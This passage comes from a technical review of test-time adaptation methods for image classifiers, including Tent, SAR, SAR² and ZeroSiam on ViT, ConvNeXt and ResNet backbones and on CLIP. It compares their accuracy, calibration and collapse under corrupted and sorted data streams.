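That counterexample is a ResNet-50 from BigTransfer, a family of pretrained networks that use group normalization. Group normalization computes its mean and variance over groups of channels within one image, so, like layer normalization, it has no stored statistics to replace. Schneider and colleagues had already found that an ordinary frozen ResNet-50 does better with group normalization (72.4 mCE) than with batch normalization (76.7). Replacing the batch-normalized network's statistics reversed the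 order by lowering its mCE to 62.2. For BigTransfer, Rusak also tried gradient steps. Entropy minimization raised mCE from 55.0 to 56.4, and robust pseudo-labelling lowered it only to 54.4.

BigTransfer has no published batch-normalized weights, so the effects of pretraining and normalization are hard to separate. A small wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C allows a closer comparison. Its error fell from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to about 18% with group normalization.

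## How does it behave in ViT and ConvNeXt, which lack batch normalization?

Like BigTransfer, most of today's strong image backbones have no batch normalization. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalization, so any gain must come from the gradient steps on γ and β.

The results vary widely by backbone. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, Tent raises the accuracy of a ViT-Base by 18 points, barely changes that of a ConvNeXt-Tiny, and lowers that of a Swin-Tiny. Collapse explains most of the poor results. A modified form of entropy minimization that suppresses collapse gains 12 to 33 points on each of five backbones, including these three.

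### What a new scale and shift can do

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Each block has two parts. Attention lets every token collect information from the others, and a small two-layer network (MLP) then processes each token separately. A layer normalization (LN) comes before each part:

x ← x + Attention(LN(x))  and then  x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

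The normalized token x̂ always goes straight into a weight matrix W, which Tent leaves fixed. So

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + Wβ

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Changing γ makes a channel count for more or less in the next computation, and changing β adds a constant. In front of attention, this alters which patches exchange information, because the attention weights come from products of tokens transformed in this way. The same γ and β apply to every patch of every image, so an update can't treat one region differently from another. A ViT-Base has 38,400 of these parameters out of roughly 86 million, or 0.04%.

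ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. Its block has only one layer normalization:

x ← x + W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(DWConv(x)))

DWConv is a convolution that mixes neighbouring positions within each channel, and GELU is a nonlinear function. The normalization comes after the convolution, so changing the normalization's affine parameters affects how the block combines channels but not how it mixes positions. In a transformer block, it affects both. This might make transformers easier to adapt, but none of the experiments below isolates this difference.

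Adapting the last normalization layer before the classifier can easily reduce entropy in two ways that don't improve classification. If γ and β grow by the same factor, the class scores (logits) spread further apart and every prediction becomes more confident, while the ranking of the classes hardly changes. If β moves in a direction that favours one class, that class's score rises for every image. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) observed both effects when they adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent. The logits grew rapidly and increasingly favoured one class.

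In Rusak's 2021 experiments with a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, adapting only the affine parameters gave a little over half the improvement of adapting all the weights. Adapting the affine parameters lowered mCE from 62.3 to 51.8, and adapting all the weights lowered it to 43.5. But Rusak used the objective of DINO instead of entropy. DINO is a self-supervised method in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different views of the same image. In Wang and colleagues' earlier ablations, which did minimize entropy, adapting all the weights didn't help.

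### One corruption at a time, in random order

The easiest stream has a single kind of corruption and images of all classes in random order. Chen and colleagues ran Tent on such streams with five backbones, at severity 5, in one online pass with batches of 64. The backbones include Swin-Tiny, a transformer whose tokens attend only within local windows, and a ResNet-50 with group normalization. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports matching results for ViT-Base and the ResNet-50, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two teams overlap and used the same weights.

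The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 corruptions. According to the weight file names, only the two ViTs were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million images, before ImageNet.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Tent's learning rate | Frozen | Tent | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-21k | 0.001 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 18.0 | 26% |
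| ViT-Small | ImageNet-21k | 0.0001 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 10.7 | 14% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 0.000025 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 1.7 | 3% |
| Swin-Tiny | None | 0.00005 | 31.3 | 29.5 | −1.8 | −3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | None | 0.00025 | 30.6 | 25.1 | −5.5 | −8% |

(Chen and colleagues print 0.0001 for ViT-Base. The 0.001 that Niu and colleagues give is probably right, since the two papers report identical Tent results for this network on another stream.)

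On ViT-Base, the gradient steps remove a quarter of all errors without re-estimated statistics. On the other backbones, the effect varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. Tent raises ViT-Small's accuracy on blurred images from 23.4% to 37.2%, but lowers it on noisy ones from 1.8% to 0.5%. ConvNeXt-Tiny gains 8 points on noise and almost nothing on other corruptions. Swin-Tiny loses 8 points on weather corruptions.

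These images are badly damaged, and a deployed model will often receive milder ones. Chen and colleagues also tested ViT-Base at lower severities, though with the images sorted by class, which makes little difference for this network. Tent raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 76.8% at severity 1 and from 53.8% to 69.5% at severity 3. This removed 28% and 34% of the errors, compared with 25% at severity 5 on the same stream. Rusak's robust networks gained mostly at severities 4 and 5, whereas Tent removes about as large a share of this ViT's errors at severity 1, where the frozen model already classifies two thirds of the images correctly, as at severity 5.

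The adapted model's confidence is much less trustworthy. Niu and colleagues found that ViT-Base's expected calibration error on the shuffled streams rose from 7.0 to 22.3 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by 18 points. For the group-normalized ResNet-50, calibration error rose from 8.4 to 48.7 points.

### Sorted classes, single images and mixed corruptions

Real image streams are rarely shuffled. A camera may record a hundred dogs in a row, or an application may have to classify one image at a time. Niu and colleagues built three harder versions of ImageNet-C to reproduce these conditions. The first presents the images class by class. The second presents them one at a time, with the learning rate scaled down to match. The third mixes all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images, so a single set of affine parameters has to work for fog, noise and blur together. Chen and colleagues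 repeated these tests on the smaller backbones.

The table shows Tent's accuracy on each stream at severity 5.

| Backbone | Frozen | Sorted by class | One image at a time | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.9 | 34.0 | – | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7 | 33.2 | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
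| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | – |

(For ViT-Small on single images, Chen and colleagues print the frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny's numbers in place of Tent's. When the single images also arrived sorted by class, Tent reached 33.9%.)

Batch normalization fails completely when images arrive sorted by class or one at a time, because statistics from a batch of only dogs, or from a single image, don't describe the whole stream. Networks without batch normalization perform fairly close to how they do on shuffled streams.

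On the class-sorted stream, Tent improves ViT-Base on 12 of the 15 corruptions, by 24 points on average, but makes it much worse on the other three. Accuracy falls from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise, from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow, and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. ViT-Small gets worse on 4 corruptions, ConvNeXt-Tiny on 9, and Swin-Tiny and the group-normalized ResNet-50 on 11 each. ConvNeXt-Tiny mostly loses a few points, while Swin-Tiny falls from 47.7% to 11.3% on fog.

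The mixed stream is the only one on which every backbone in the comparison loses accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny loses the least, at 7 points. ViT-Base loses 13 points, but only because the images are so badly corrupted. On the same mixture at severity 3, Tent raises its accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%. The group-normalized ResNet-50 still falls at severity 3, from 54.0% to 33.1%.

Each single-corruption stream starts from a fresh copy of the backbone. If the model instead carries its changes from one corruption to the next, one collapse can ruin its accuracy on all the later corruptions. Niu and colleagues ran ViT-Base through the 15 corruptions this way, with images sorted by class. Tent's accuracy was 32.5% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, then fell to 0.3% on shot noise and stayed at or below 0.4% for the rest.

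Han, Na and Hwang (2025) got a very different result from a similar test in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. They also adapted a ViT through the 15 corruptions in the same order without resetting it, but Tent reduced error on every corruption and lowered the average from 55.8% to 51.0%. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. In a demonstration, they show Tent collapsing at the third corruption, and they remark that entropy minimization avoids collapse in such sequences by learning slowly.

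Tent's slow learning limits how much it improves the model. In the same comparison, pseudo-labelling had lower errors than Tent on each of the first nine corruptions, for example 45.2% compared with 52.2% on Gaussian noise. It then collapsed on fog, the tenth, and got nearly every later image wrong. A supervised run reached an average error of 35.7%, so Tent achieved only about a quarter of the error reduction possible for this ViT.

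### How a network collapses

The entropy of a single prediction has a simple gradient. For the logit zₖ of class k,

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

A descent step on the entropy H raises the scores of classes whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the others. With the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), H is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.41, so only the first class's score rises.

The network starts to collapse to a single class when that class is the top prediction for too many images. All images share the affine parameters, so each step that raises the class's probability on one image tends to raise it on the rest. The class then becomes the top prediction for more images, and their gradients raise its probability further. Once the class has nearly all the probability on every image, the gradient vanishes and nothing moves the network back.

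Niu and colleagues tested a group-normalized ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the size of the gradient rose sharply and then dropped almost to zero as the network began to give every image the same label. The decline started after about 120 batches, or 7,700 images. At severity 3, the gradient stayed in a normal range and adaptation worked.

They also looked for warning signs inside the network. Their most useful measure, called inequity, takes the average feature vector μ of a batch and classifies it:

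I = log K − H(softmax(h(μ)))

where h is the classifier and K the number of classes. An average over many classes shouldn't look like any one of them, so a healthy network is very unsure about it and I is close to zero. A high value means that the features already lean towards a particular class. Inequity rises with severity even in the frozen model, and it speeds up before a collapse.

The bias that a corruption causes in the frozen model often determines which class Tent collapses to. In eight collapses of the ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, Tent usually settled on the class that the frozen model's average features already favoured.

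Niu and colleagues strengthened this case with an intervention on the ResNet-50. Before starting Tent, they took a few gradient steps to reduce both this bias and redundancy, their measure of how strongly different features correlate. Without these steps, Tent lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 17.9% to 2.6%. After six steps, accuracy with Tent reached 33.5%. So Tent could improve the network substantially under this corruption, but whether it did depended on the network's state when adaptation began.

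This helps explain why collapse varies so much between backbones. Two networks with the same accuracy can distribute their errors differently across classes. The errors' effects on the shared parameters add up when they concentrate on one class, rather than partly canceling as they do when spread over many.

### SAR filters images and looks for flat regions

Niu and colleagues proposed a remedy called SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It changes Tent in four ways:

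1. It skips images whose entropy is above 0.4 log K, which is 2.76 for 1,000 classes. Many of the largest gradients come from such images.
2. For the remaining images it looks for a flat region of the entropy surface. It first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest, ε = ρ∇H/‖∇H‖ with ρ = 0.05. It then computes the gradient at that worse point and applies it to the original parameters. In a flat region, a few bad updates do less harm.
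3. If a running average of the entropy falls below 0.2, it restores the original parameters, since such low entropy usually means that the network has collapsed.
4. It leaves the deepest layers alone, because they are the most sensitive.

Most of the gain on mixed corruptions comes from the filter, which raises ViT-Base's accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%. The search for flat regions adds 2 more points. The reset matters in only a few cases, but its effect in those is large. On snow-corrupted images sorted by class, it raises ViT-Base's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%.

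SAR's effect still depends on the backbone. Over the class-sorted streams, it raises ViT-Base's accuracy to 58.0% but leaves Swin-Tiny at 28.5%, below the frozen model. ConvNeXt-Tiny improves by only half a point on average because SAR collapses on fog, where accuracy falls from 39.5% to 8.4%. SAR filters out high-entropy samples, but low entropy is a poor test of reliability when a network is confidently wrong, and the gradients from the remaining samples can still favour one class.

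The 2025 extension, SAR², addresses the bias directly by adding penalties for inequity and redundancy to the loss. It calculates them from a running average of the features for each predicted class, so even a single image can produce a meaningful update. On the class-sorted streams, it reaches 64.6% with ViT-Base and 51.7% with the group-normalized ResNet-50. On the mixed stream, it reaches 61.2% and 43.3%, respectively.

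Much of this comes from the inequity penalty. On shuffled streams, adding it to plain Tent raised accuracy from 47.9% to 59.3% for ViT-Base and from 25.1% to 48.9% for the ResNet-50. Calibration error fell to 4.9 and 7.5 percentage points, slightly better than in the frozen models. Minimizing entropy therefore does not have to cause the poor calibration seen with Tent.

### ZeroSiam gives the shortcut somewhere else to go

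ZeroSiam, the method of Chen and colleagues, doesn't filter anything. It inserts a small linear layer h between the features and the classifier, and obtains two predictions from the same features z:

pʳ = softmax(g(z))  and  pᵒ = softmax(g(h(z)))

where g is the classifier. The layer h starts as the identity, so at first the two predictions agree. The method then minimizes

L = H(pᵒ) + D(pᵒ, pʳ)

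D is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The method treats pʳ as fixed when computing the gradient, and the updates change h and the backbone's affine parameters. The final prediction for each image is pʳ, which doesn't pass through h.

The idea is that a linear layer easily learns crude shortcuts, such as boosting one class everywhere, so h learns them first. Its prediction then moves away from pʳ, and the divergence term penalizes the difference. In line with this, h moved further from the identity when the class order of the stream was more unbalanced. On the class-sorted streams, ViT-Base scored 47.3% with Tent, 60.7% even with a fixed random h, and 64.1% with a learned one.

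Collapsed solutions can still minimize the loss, so Chen and colleagues' claim that this design rules them out as minima can't be literally true. If both predictions give all the probability to the same class, the entropy and the divergence are both zero, which is the lowest possible loss. Their convergence proof also assumes that pʳ hasn't collapsed. Any protection the method offers must therefore come from the path that learning takes, and the evidence for it is experimental.

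That evidence is good. The table shows accuracy on the class-sorted streams at severity 5. The last column gives ZeroSiam's relative gain over the frozen model.

| Backbone | Frozen | Tent | SAR | ZeroSiam | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 49% |
| ViT-Small | 22.9 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 51.5 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 50.3 | 24% |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 50.4 | 28% |
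| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.6 | 30% |

On shuffled streams, ZeroSiam reaches 62.6% with ViT-Base, 49.2% with ViT-Small, 46.4% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 47.2% with Swin-Tiny and 48.6% with the ResNet-50. On mixed corruptions, it improves on the frozen models by less for every backbone, by 27 points for ViT-Base and 8 to 19 for the others. SAR² does slightly better than ZeroSiam on the two backbones that both papers test, and clearly better on mixed corruptions.

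For ViT-Base, about two thirds of ZeroSiam's advantage over Tent comes from shot noise, snow and frost, the three corruptions on which Tent collapsed. On the other 12 corruptions, ZeroSiam scores about 7 points higher than Tent.

ZeroSiam also uses a higher learning rate than Tent for the affine parameters, ten times as high on four of the backbones and five times as high on ViT-Base. The higher rate alone doesn't explain the result, because ZeroSiam beat Tent by 11 to 28 points across a range of learning rates for ViT-Base. It seems more likely that preventing collapse makes the larger steps safe.

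As a stress test, Chen and colleagues also adapted each model, one image at a time, using only images that the frozen model had misclassified. They then tested it on the full set. Tent still raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 54.7% to 77.5% on brightness changes and from 44.5% to 71.6% on pixelation, but accuracy fell below 2% on 8 of the 15 corruptions. ZeroSiam averaged 52.0% over all backbones and groups of corruptions, compared with 29.0% for the frozen models.

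This counts against the idea that a strong backbone gains more because its predictions are more often right, since accurate labels evidently aren't necessary. A wrong prediction may still contain useful information, for example when the correct class is a close second, or when the update strengthens features that help classify other images.

### Architecture, normalization and pretraining

Layer normalization may not explain the success of ViT-Base. Niu and colleagues recommend networks with group or layer normalization, and batch normalization is clearly worse on hard streams, but the order can reverse on easy ones. Under shuffled Gaussian noise at severity 5, Tent improves their batch-normalized ResNet-50 and damages the group-normalized one. That comparison isn't clean either, because the group-normalized weights come from a newer training recipe, and the frozen networks start at 30.6%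 and 18.0%.

ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny use layer normalization but gain little or nothing from Tent, so layer normalization isn't enough for Tent to help. Neither is attention, which Swin-Tiny also uses.

The remaining explanation is pretraining. Tent gives large gains to the two backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k but not to the other three, which fits Rusak's finding that the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt tolerated a high learning rate. But these two backbones are also the only plain ViTs in the comparison, and Tent's learning rate for them is between 4 and 40 times the rate for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Five networks are too few to separate the effects of pretraining, architecture and learning rate. Comparing ViT-Base with ViT-Small doesn't isolate size either, because the larger model also trained with stronger augmentation, according to the file names.

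Frozen accuracy is a poor predictor of whether Tent will work. Chen and colleagues suggest that collapse is worse on weaker models, whose low accuracy makes the gradients unreliable, and give ConvNeXt-Tiny as an example. But on ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt-Tiny is the strongest of their five frozen models, and the weakest, ViT-Small, gains 11 points on shuffled streams.

ZeroSiam's results suggest that the backbones differ mostly in stability. On the class-sorted streams, four of the five finish between 50.3% and 51.6%, although they start between 22.9% and 34.7%. ViT-Small finishes level with the ResNet-50 despite having more pretraining data. Only ViT-Base finishes higher, and with 86 million parameters it is about three times the size of ConvNeXt-Tiny. Size may matter more here than it did for Rusak's batch-normalized networks, although ViT-Base's stronger augmentation could also explain its lead.

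Some of ViT-Base's large gain may come from repairing a weakness that a better-prepared model doesn't have. The frozen ViT-Base gets only 9.4% right under Gaussian noise at severity 5, while the frozen ViT of Han and colleagues gets 47.0% on the same type of corruption. Model size, training or image preprocessing could each cause a gap like that. On the stronger ViT, Tent removed 9% of the errors and SAR 19%. Ranked entropy minimization, the method that Han and colleagues propose, removed 30%. It hides more and more of the main object and trains the model to give similar answers, with less confidence as more is hidden. The stronger ViT could therefore still improve, but plain entropy minimization achieved only a small part of that improvement.

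None of these backbones is especially strong by current standards. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues list DINOv2 or DINOv3, the much larger successors of DINO, among the networks they adapted. ConvNeXt and Swin are available with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, so adapting both versions of each at the same learning rates would be a simple way to separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the architecture.

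## Does updating the image encoder's normalization parameters help CLIP?

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. It learned to do this from hundreds of millions of images and their captions, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network ends in a layer that learned its 1,000 classes from labelled photographs. If broad pretraining makes adaptation unnecessary, CLIP should do as well without it.

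On natural shifts, Tent changes CLIP's error rate by less than one point. Frozen CLIP does badly on corrupted images, so it has a lot of room to improve there, but minimizing entropy alone can make it less accurate or even useless.

### From class names to an entropy gradient

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors (embeddings) in the same space. Training pulled each image towards its own caption and pushed it away from other captions. To classify an image, CLIP encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and scales all vectors to length one. The cosine similarity between the image embedding z and the text embedding tₖ of class k is then their dot product, and

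pₖ = exp(tₖ·z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ·z / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the class probabilities. At a common value of 0.01, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable.

The wording of the phrases affects CLIP's accuracy. Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, compared a single phrase per class with an average over many templates, such as "a sketch of a" and "a painting of a". For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder (a ViT-Base with patches of 16 by 16 pixels), averaging lowered the error on ImageNet-R from 26.0% to 22.5%. It adds almost no computation when the model is used, because the text embeddings stay the same for every image.

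Tent can treat CLIP as an ordinary classifier whose logits are tₖ·z / τ. If only the image encoder adapts, the text embeddings are constants and the entropy gradient enters through z:

∂H/∂z = −(1/τ) Σₖ pₖ (log pₖ + H) tₖ

A descent step on the entropy H moves the image embedding towards the text embeddings of classes with probability above e^(−H) and away from the others. Backpropagation passes the embedding's gradient to the encoder's normalization parameters, γ and β.

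Because CLIP scales z to length one, lengthening the embedding can't lower the entropy as it can in an ordinary classifier. In CLIP's vision transformers, only a linear projection follows the last normalization layer, so multiplying that layer's γ and β by the same factor lengthens the embedding without changing its direction. The cosines and the entropy stay the same. However, a shift in β can still lower the entropy by turning every image embedding towards the same class name, and at such a low temperature a small turn is enough.

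### Re-estimation breaks CLIP's ResNets

Some CLIP models use a ResNet with batch normalization as the image encoder. When Döbler and colleagues re-estimated the normalization statistics on each test batch, the average error over their datasets rose from 50.2% to 74.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 46.8% to 71.0% for the ResNet-101. That is far worse than the small losses Schneider and colleagues saw on Instagram-pretrained networks. Döbler and colleagues suggest that the error rose because pretraining used much larger batches and far more varied images. The second reason is much the same as the one Nado and colleagues suggested.

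They concluded that CLIP's ResNets are unsuitable for test-time adaptation and dropped them. But Rusak's result with EfficientNet-L2 showed that re-estimation is optional. Taking the gradient steps on a CLIP ResNet without re-estimation would separate the effects of the two.

### Natural shifts leave little to gain

In their main comparison, Döbler and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on vision transformers across 17 datasets. They used averaged prompts, batches of 64, and the settings recommended in each method's paper. The methods updated only the image encoder. On datasets with several kinds of shift, such as ImageNet-C, the model kept adapting from one kind to the next.

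The table gives error rates in percent for shuffled images. CMF, one of the two best methods in the comparison, uses a Kalman filter to balance adaptation against drift from the original weights. EuroSAT is a set of low-resolution satellite images.

| Test set | ViT-B/16, frozen | Tent | CMF | ViT-L/14, frozen | Tent | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.7 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
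| ImageNet-V2 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.9 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 51.7 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 38.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 73.8 | 75.4 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| EuroSAT | 51.8 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 36.3 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 27.6 |

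On the four natural shifts, Tent's largest improvement is 0.9 points, for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R. The other changes are 0.3 points or less, and neither model improves on ImageNet-V2. Averaging text templates instead of using one helps more, lowering ViT-B/16's error by 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, 2.4 on ImageNet-A, 3.5 on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-Sketch.

The averages in the last row are misleading. For ViT-B/16, about 90% of Tent's average gain comes from EuroSAT, and over the other 16 datasets it gains less than 0.1 points.

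Tent may have taken steps that were too small or too few, since its settings came from other networks and ImageNet-A supplies only 118 batches, but the same settings cut the EuroSAT error by 8.5 points. To see what sets EuroSAT apart, Döbler and colleagues examined the image embeddings before and after adaptation with ROID, a method that improves EuroSAT results even more than Tent does. EuroSAT's classes overlapped heavily in the frozen encoder and were much more distinct after adaptation. The breeds in a dataset of pet photographs were already well separated, and adaptation changed the error there very little. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the frozen encoder can already tell the classes apart, as CLIP's can on most natural images. Part of the EuroSAT error also comes from the wording of the prompt. With a single template, changing the phrase to "a blurry satellite photo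 of" cut the error from 58.5% to 46.3%.

CMF's gains on natural shifts are also small, but they don't shrink on the better model. On ImageNet-R, CMF removes 7% of ViT-B/16's errors and 9% of ViT-L/14's. It removes 3% and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch, and 1% and 4% on ImageNet-A. These gains aren't evidence that Tent's objective alone helps, because CMF adds a good deal to it.

Another group's benchmark gives a similar result on natural shifts. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods on ViT-B/16 in one code base, including BATCLIP (Maharana and colleagues, 2025). BATCLIP makes predictions more confident while keeping classes apart and images matched to their text. It adapts normalization parameters in both encoders, so its results don't isolate the effect of updating the image encoder. Averaged over the four natural shifts, it raised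 accuracy only from 57.20% to 57.46%. That average includes a larger gain on ImageNet-R (73.98% to 75.99%) and a loss on ImageNet-Sketch (46.08% to 44.33%).

Updating the text encoder as well doesn't seem to help. When Döbler and colleagues used Tent to update both encoders of ViT-B/16, it did 1.8 points worse on average than when they updated only the image encoder. Updating both also takes a lot of computation, because every step changes the text embeddings. With the usual templates, ImageNet's classes need 80,000 phrases, and the model would have to encode all of them again after each batch.

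For natural shifts, then, CLIP's pretraining makes the entropy update mostly unnecessary. It rarely does harm either.

### Corruptions: more to gain and more to lose

Broad pretraining hasn't made CLIP robust to damaged images. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) reports that a ViT-B/16 CLIP trained on the public LAION-2B collection classifies 67.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 23.1% of images at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. That is lower than the 29.9% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-Base that Niu and colleagues adapted and the 34.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

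Better prompts don't solve this problem. Averaging 80 templates raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.9 points. Adachi and colleagues named the correct type of corruption in each prompt, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", and accuracy fell slightly. If the image embedding no longer represents the object, changing the text can't restore that information, so any fix has to change the image encoder.

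Döbler and colleagues updated the image encoder's normalization parameters with all six methods, on shuffled images and on images sorted by class. ETA is EATA without the part that needs source data. DeYO gives more weight to images whose prediction depends on the object's shape. ROID weights images by certainty and diversity, and repeatedly mixes the original parameters back in. The table gives error rates in percent on ImageNet-C.

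| Method | ViT-B/16, shuffled | ViT-B/16, sorted | ViT-L/14, shuffled | ViT-L/14, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 73.8 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Tent | 75.4 | 93.9 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| ETA | 69.1 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| SAR | 70.0 | 69.9 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| DeYO | 71.3 | 99.7 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| CMF | 66.1 | 59.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| ROID | 65.7 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 41.7 |

Tent harms the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and helps the larger one, ViT-L/14. On sorted images, ViT-B/16 gets nearly everything wrong, while ViT-L/14 does better than it does on shuffled images. This fits the idea that a better model produces better signals for its own training. But other methods can still harm a larger model, since ETA raises ViT-L/14's error by 19 points on the sorted stream.

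CMF and ROID lower the error on shuffled images by 7 to 8 points, which removes 10% to 14% of the errors. The share removed is slightly higher for ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/16. Their much larger gains on sorted images cannot be credited to the normalization updates alone, because both methods also correct their predictions for the mix of classes in the incoming images, which helps a great deal when neighbouring images share a class. Sorting gives them a similar boost on ImageNet-R, where ROID's error with ViT-B/16 is 21.1% on shuffled images and 10.4% on sorted ones.

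Döbler and colleagues also tested ViT-H/14, a still larger CLIP model. Averaged over the datasets, the absolute gains shrank as the frozen models improved, but all six methods still helped, and CMF gained the most, at about 1 point. Model size isn't the only factor, though. On EVA-CLIP, a family of CLIP models with an improved training procedure, Tent and DeYO failed to beat the frozen model.

BATCLIP does much better on corruptions than on natural shifts. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 25.51% to 30.91%, more than any other method tested. Adachi and colleagues tested it on the LAION model and found a similar average gain, from 23.1% to 27.3%, though the effect varied by corruption. Accuracy rose from 6.1% to 12.6% under Gaussian noise but fell from 54.9% to 50.0% on brightened images.

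In the same test, Adachi and colleagues included Mint, a 2025 method by Bao and colleagues that updates the layer-normalization parameters of the image encoder. Instead of minimizing entropy, Mint pulls images of the same predicted class together and pushes different classes apart. It reached 29.1%, a gain of 6 points. Updating these few parameters can therefore recover part of the lost accuracy, and the entropy objective is less reliable than the choice to update them.

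### Repeated steps on tiny images

The number of steps per batch also matters. The code for CLIPTTA (Lafon et al., 2025), a contrastive adaptation method for CLIP, includes an implementation of Tent that takes ten steps on every batch instead of one. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang et al., 2026) used that implementation on a ViT-B/16 CLIP, updating only the visual normalization parameters, and also tested a version with one step and a learning rate ten times as high.

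Their own method, MIRA, tries to identify which confident predictions are reliable. It adds random noise to the text embeddings many times and checks whether an image's prediction stays the same. Images with stable, confident predictions get more weight in the entropy loss. The noisy text embeddings are used only for this test and for the loss, and the original ones stay fixed.

| Test set | Steps per batch | Tent, accuracy | Tent with MIRA, accuracy | Tent, calibration error | Tent with MIRA, calibration error |
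|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 56.4% | 58.7% | 36.3 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 1 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 31.3% | 35.3% | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 1 | 27.8% | 32.7% | 56.0 | 47.8 |

The calibration errors are very high. In the one-step run on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's average confidence was 94%, but only 53% of its predictions were correct. MIRA reduces this gap, but most of it remains.

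Kim and colleagues don't report the frozen CLIP's accuracy on these datasets, so their comparison doesn't show that Tent improves on no adaptation. They also test only the Tent implementation from CLIPTTA's code, not CLIPTTA itself. Some of MIRA's advantage may come from a stronger push towards confident predictions, because its loss contains two entropy terms and Tent's has one. On a ResNet-34, doubling Tent's loss raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.2% to 36.6%, close to MIRA's 37.0%. They didn't run this control on CLIP.

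### Why noise makes CLIP easy to collapse

Adachi and colleagues trace CLIP's trouble with corruption to the way damaged images crowd together in the embedding space. They measure this crowding with the uniformity loss,

U = E[exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²)]

where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of two random images. It reaches 1 if all images have the same embedding and falls as they spread out. For the LAION model, U is 0.51 on clean ImageNet images and 0.50 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C it averages 0.72, and under Gaussian noise it reaches 0.86. Converted roughly into cosines, two random clean images have a similarity of about 0.67, and two noisy ones about 0.92.

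The distance between the image embeddings as a group and the text embeddings hardly changes between datasets (1.32 on average for ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and 1.31 for ImageNet-C). This helps explain why methods that only shift embeddings or text towards each other can work for drawings but fail for noise. Drawings remain distinct from one another after encoding, whereas the encoder has already discarded much of what distinguished the noisy images.

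Crowding also makes collapse more likely. Images whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction have similar class probabilities, so their updates push the encoder towards predicting the same few classes.

When Adachi and colleagues minimized entropy alone, accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped from 23.1% to 0.2%, where random guessing would give 0.1%. But this wasn't Tent. They left the normalization parameters alone and trained LoRA adapters, small added matrices that change the attention weights:

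W → W + AB

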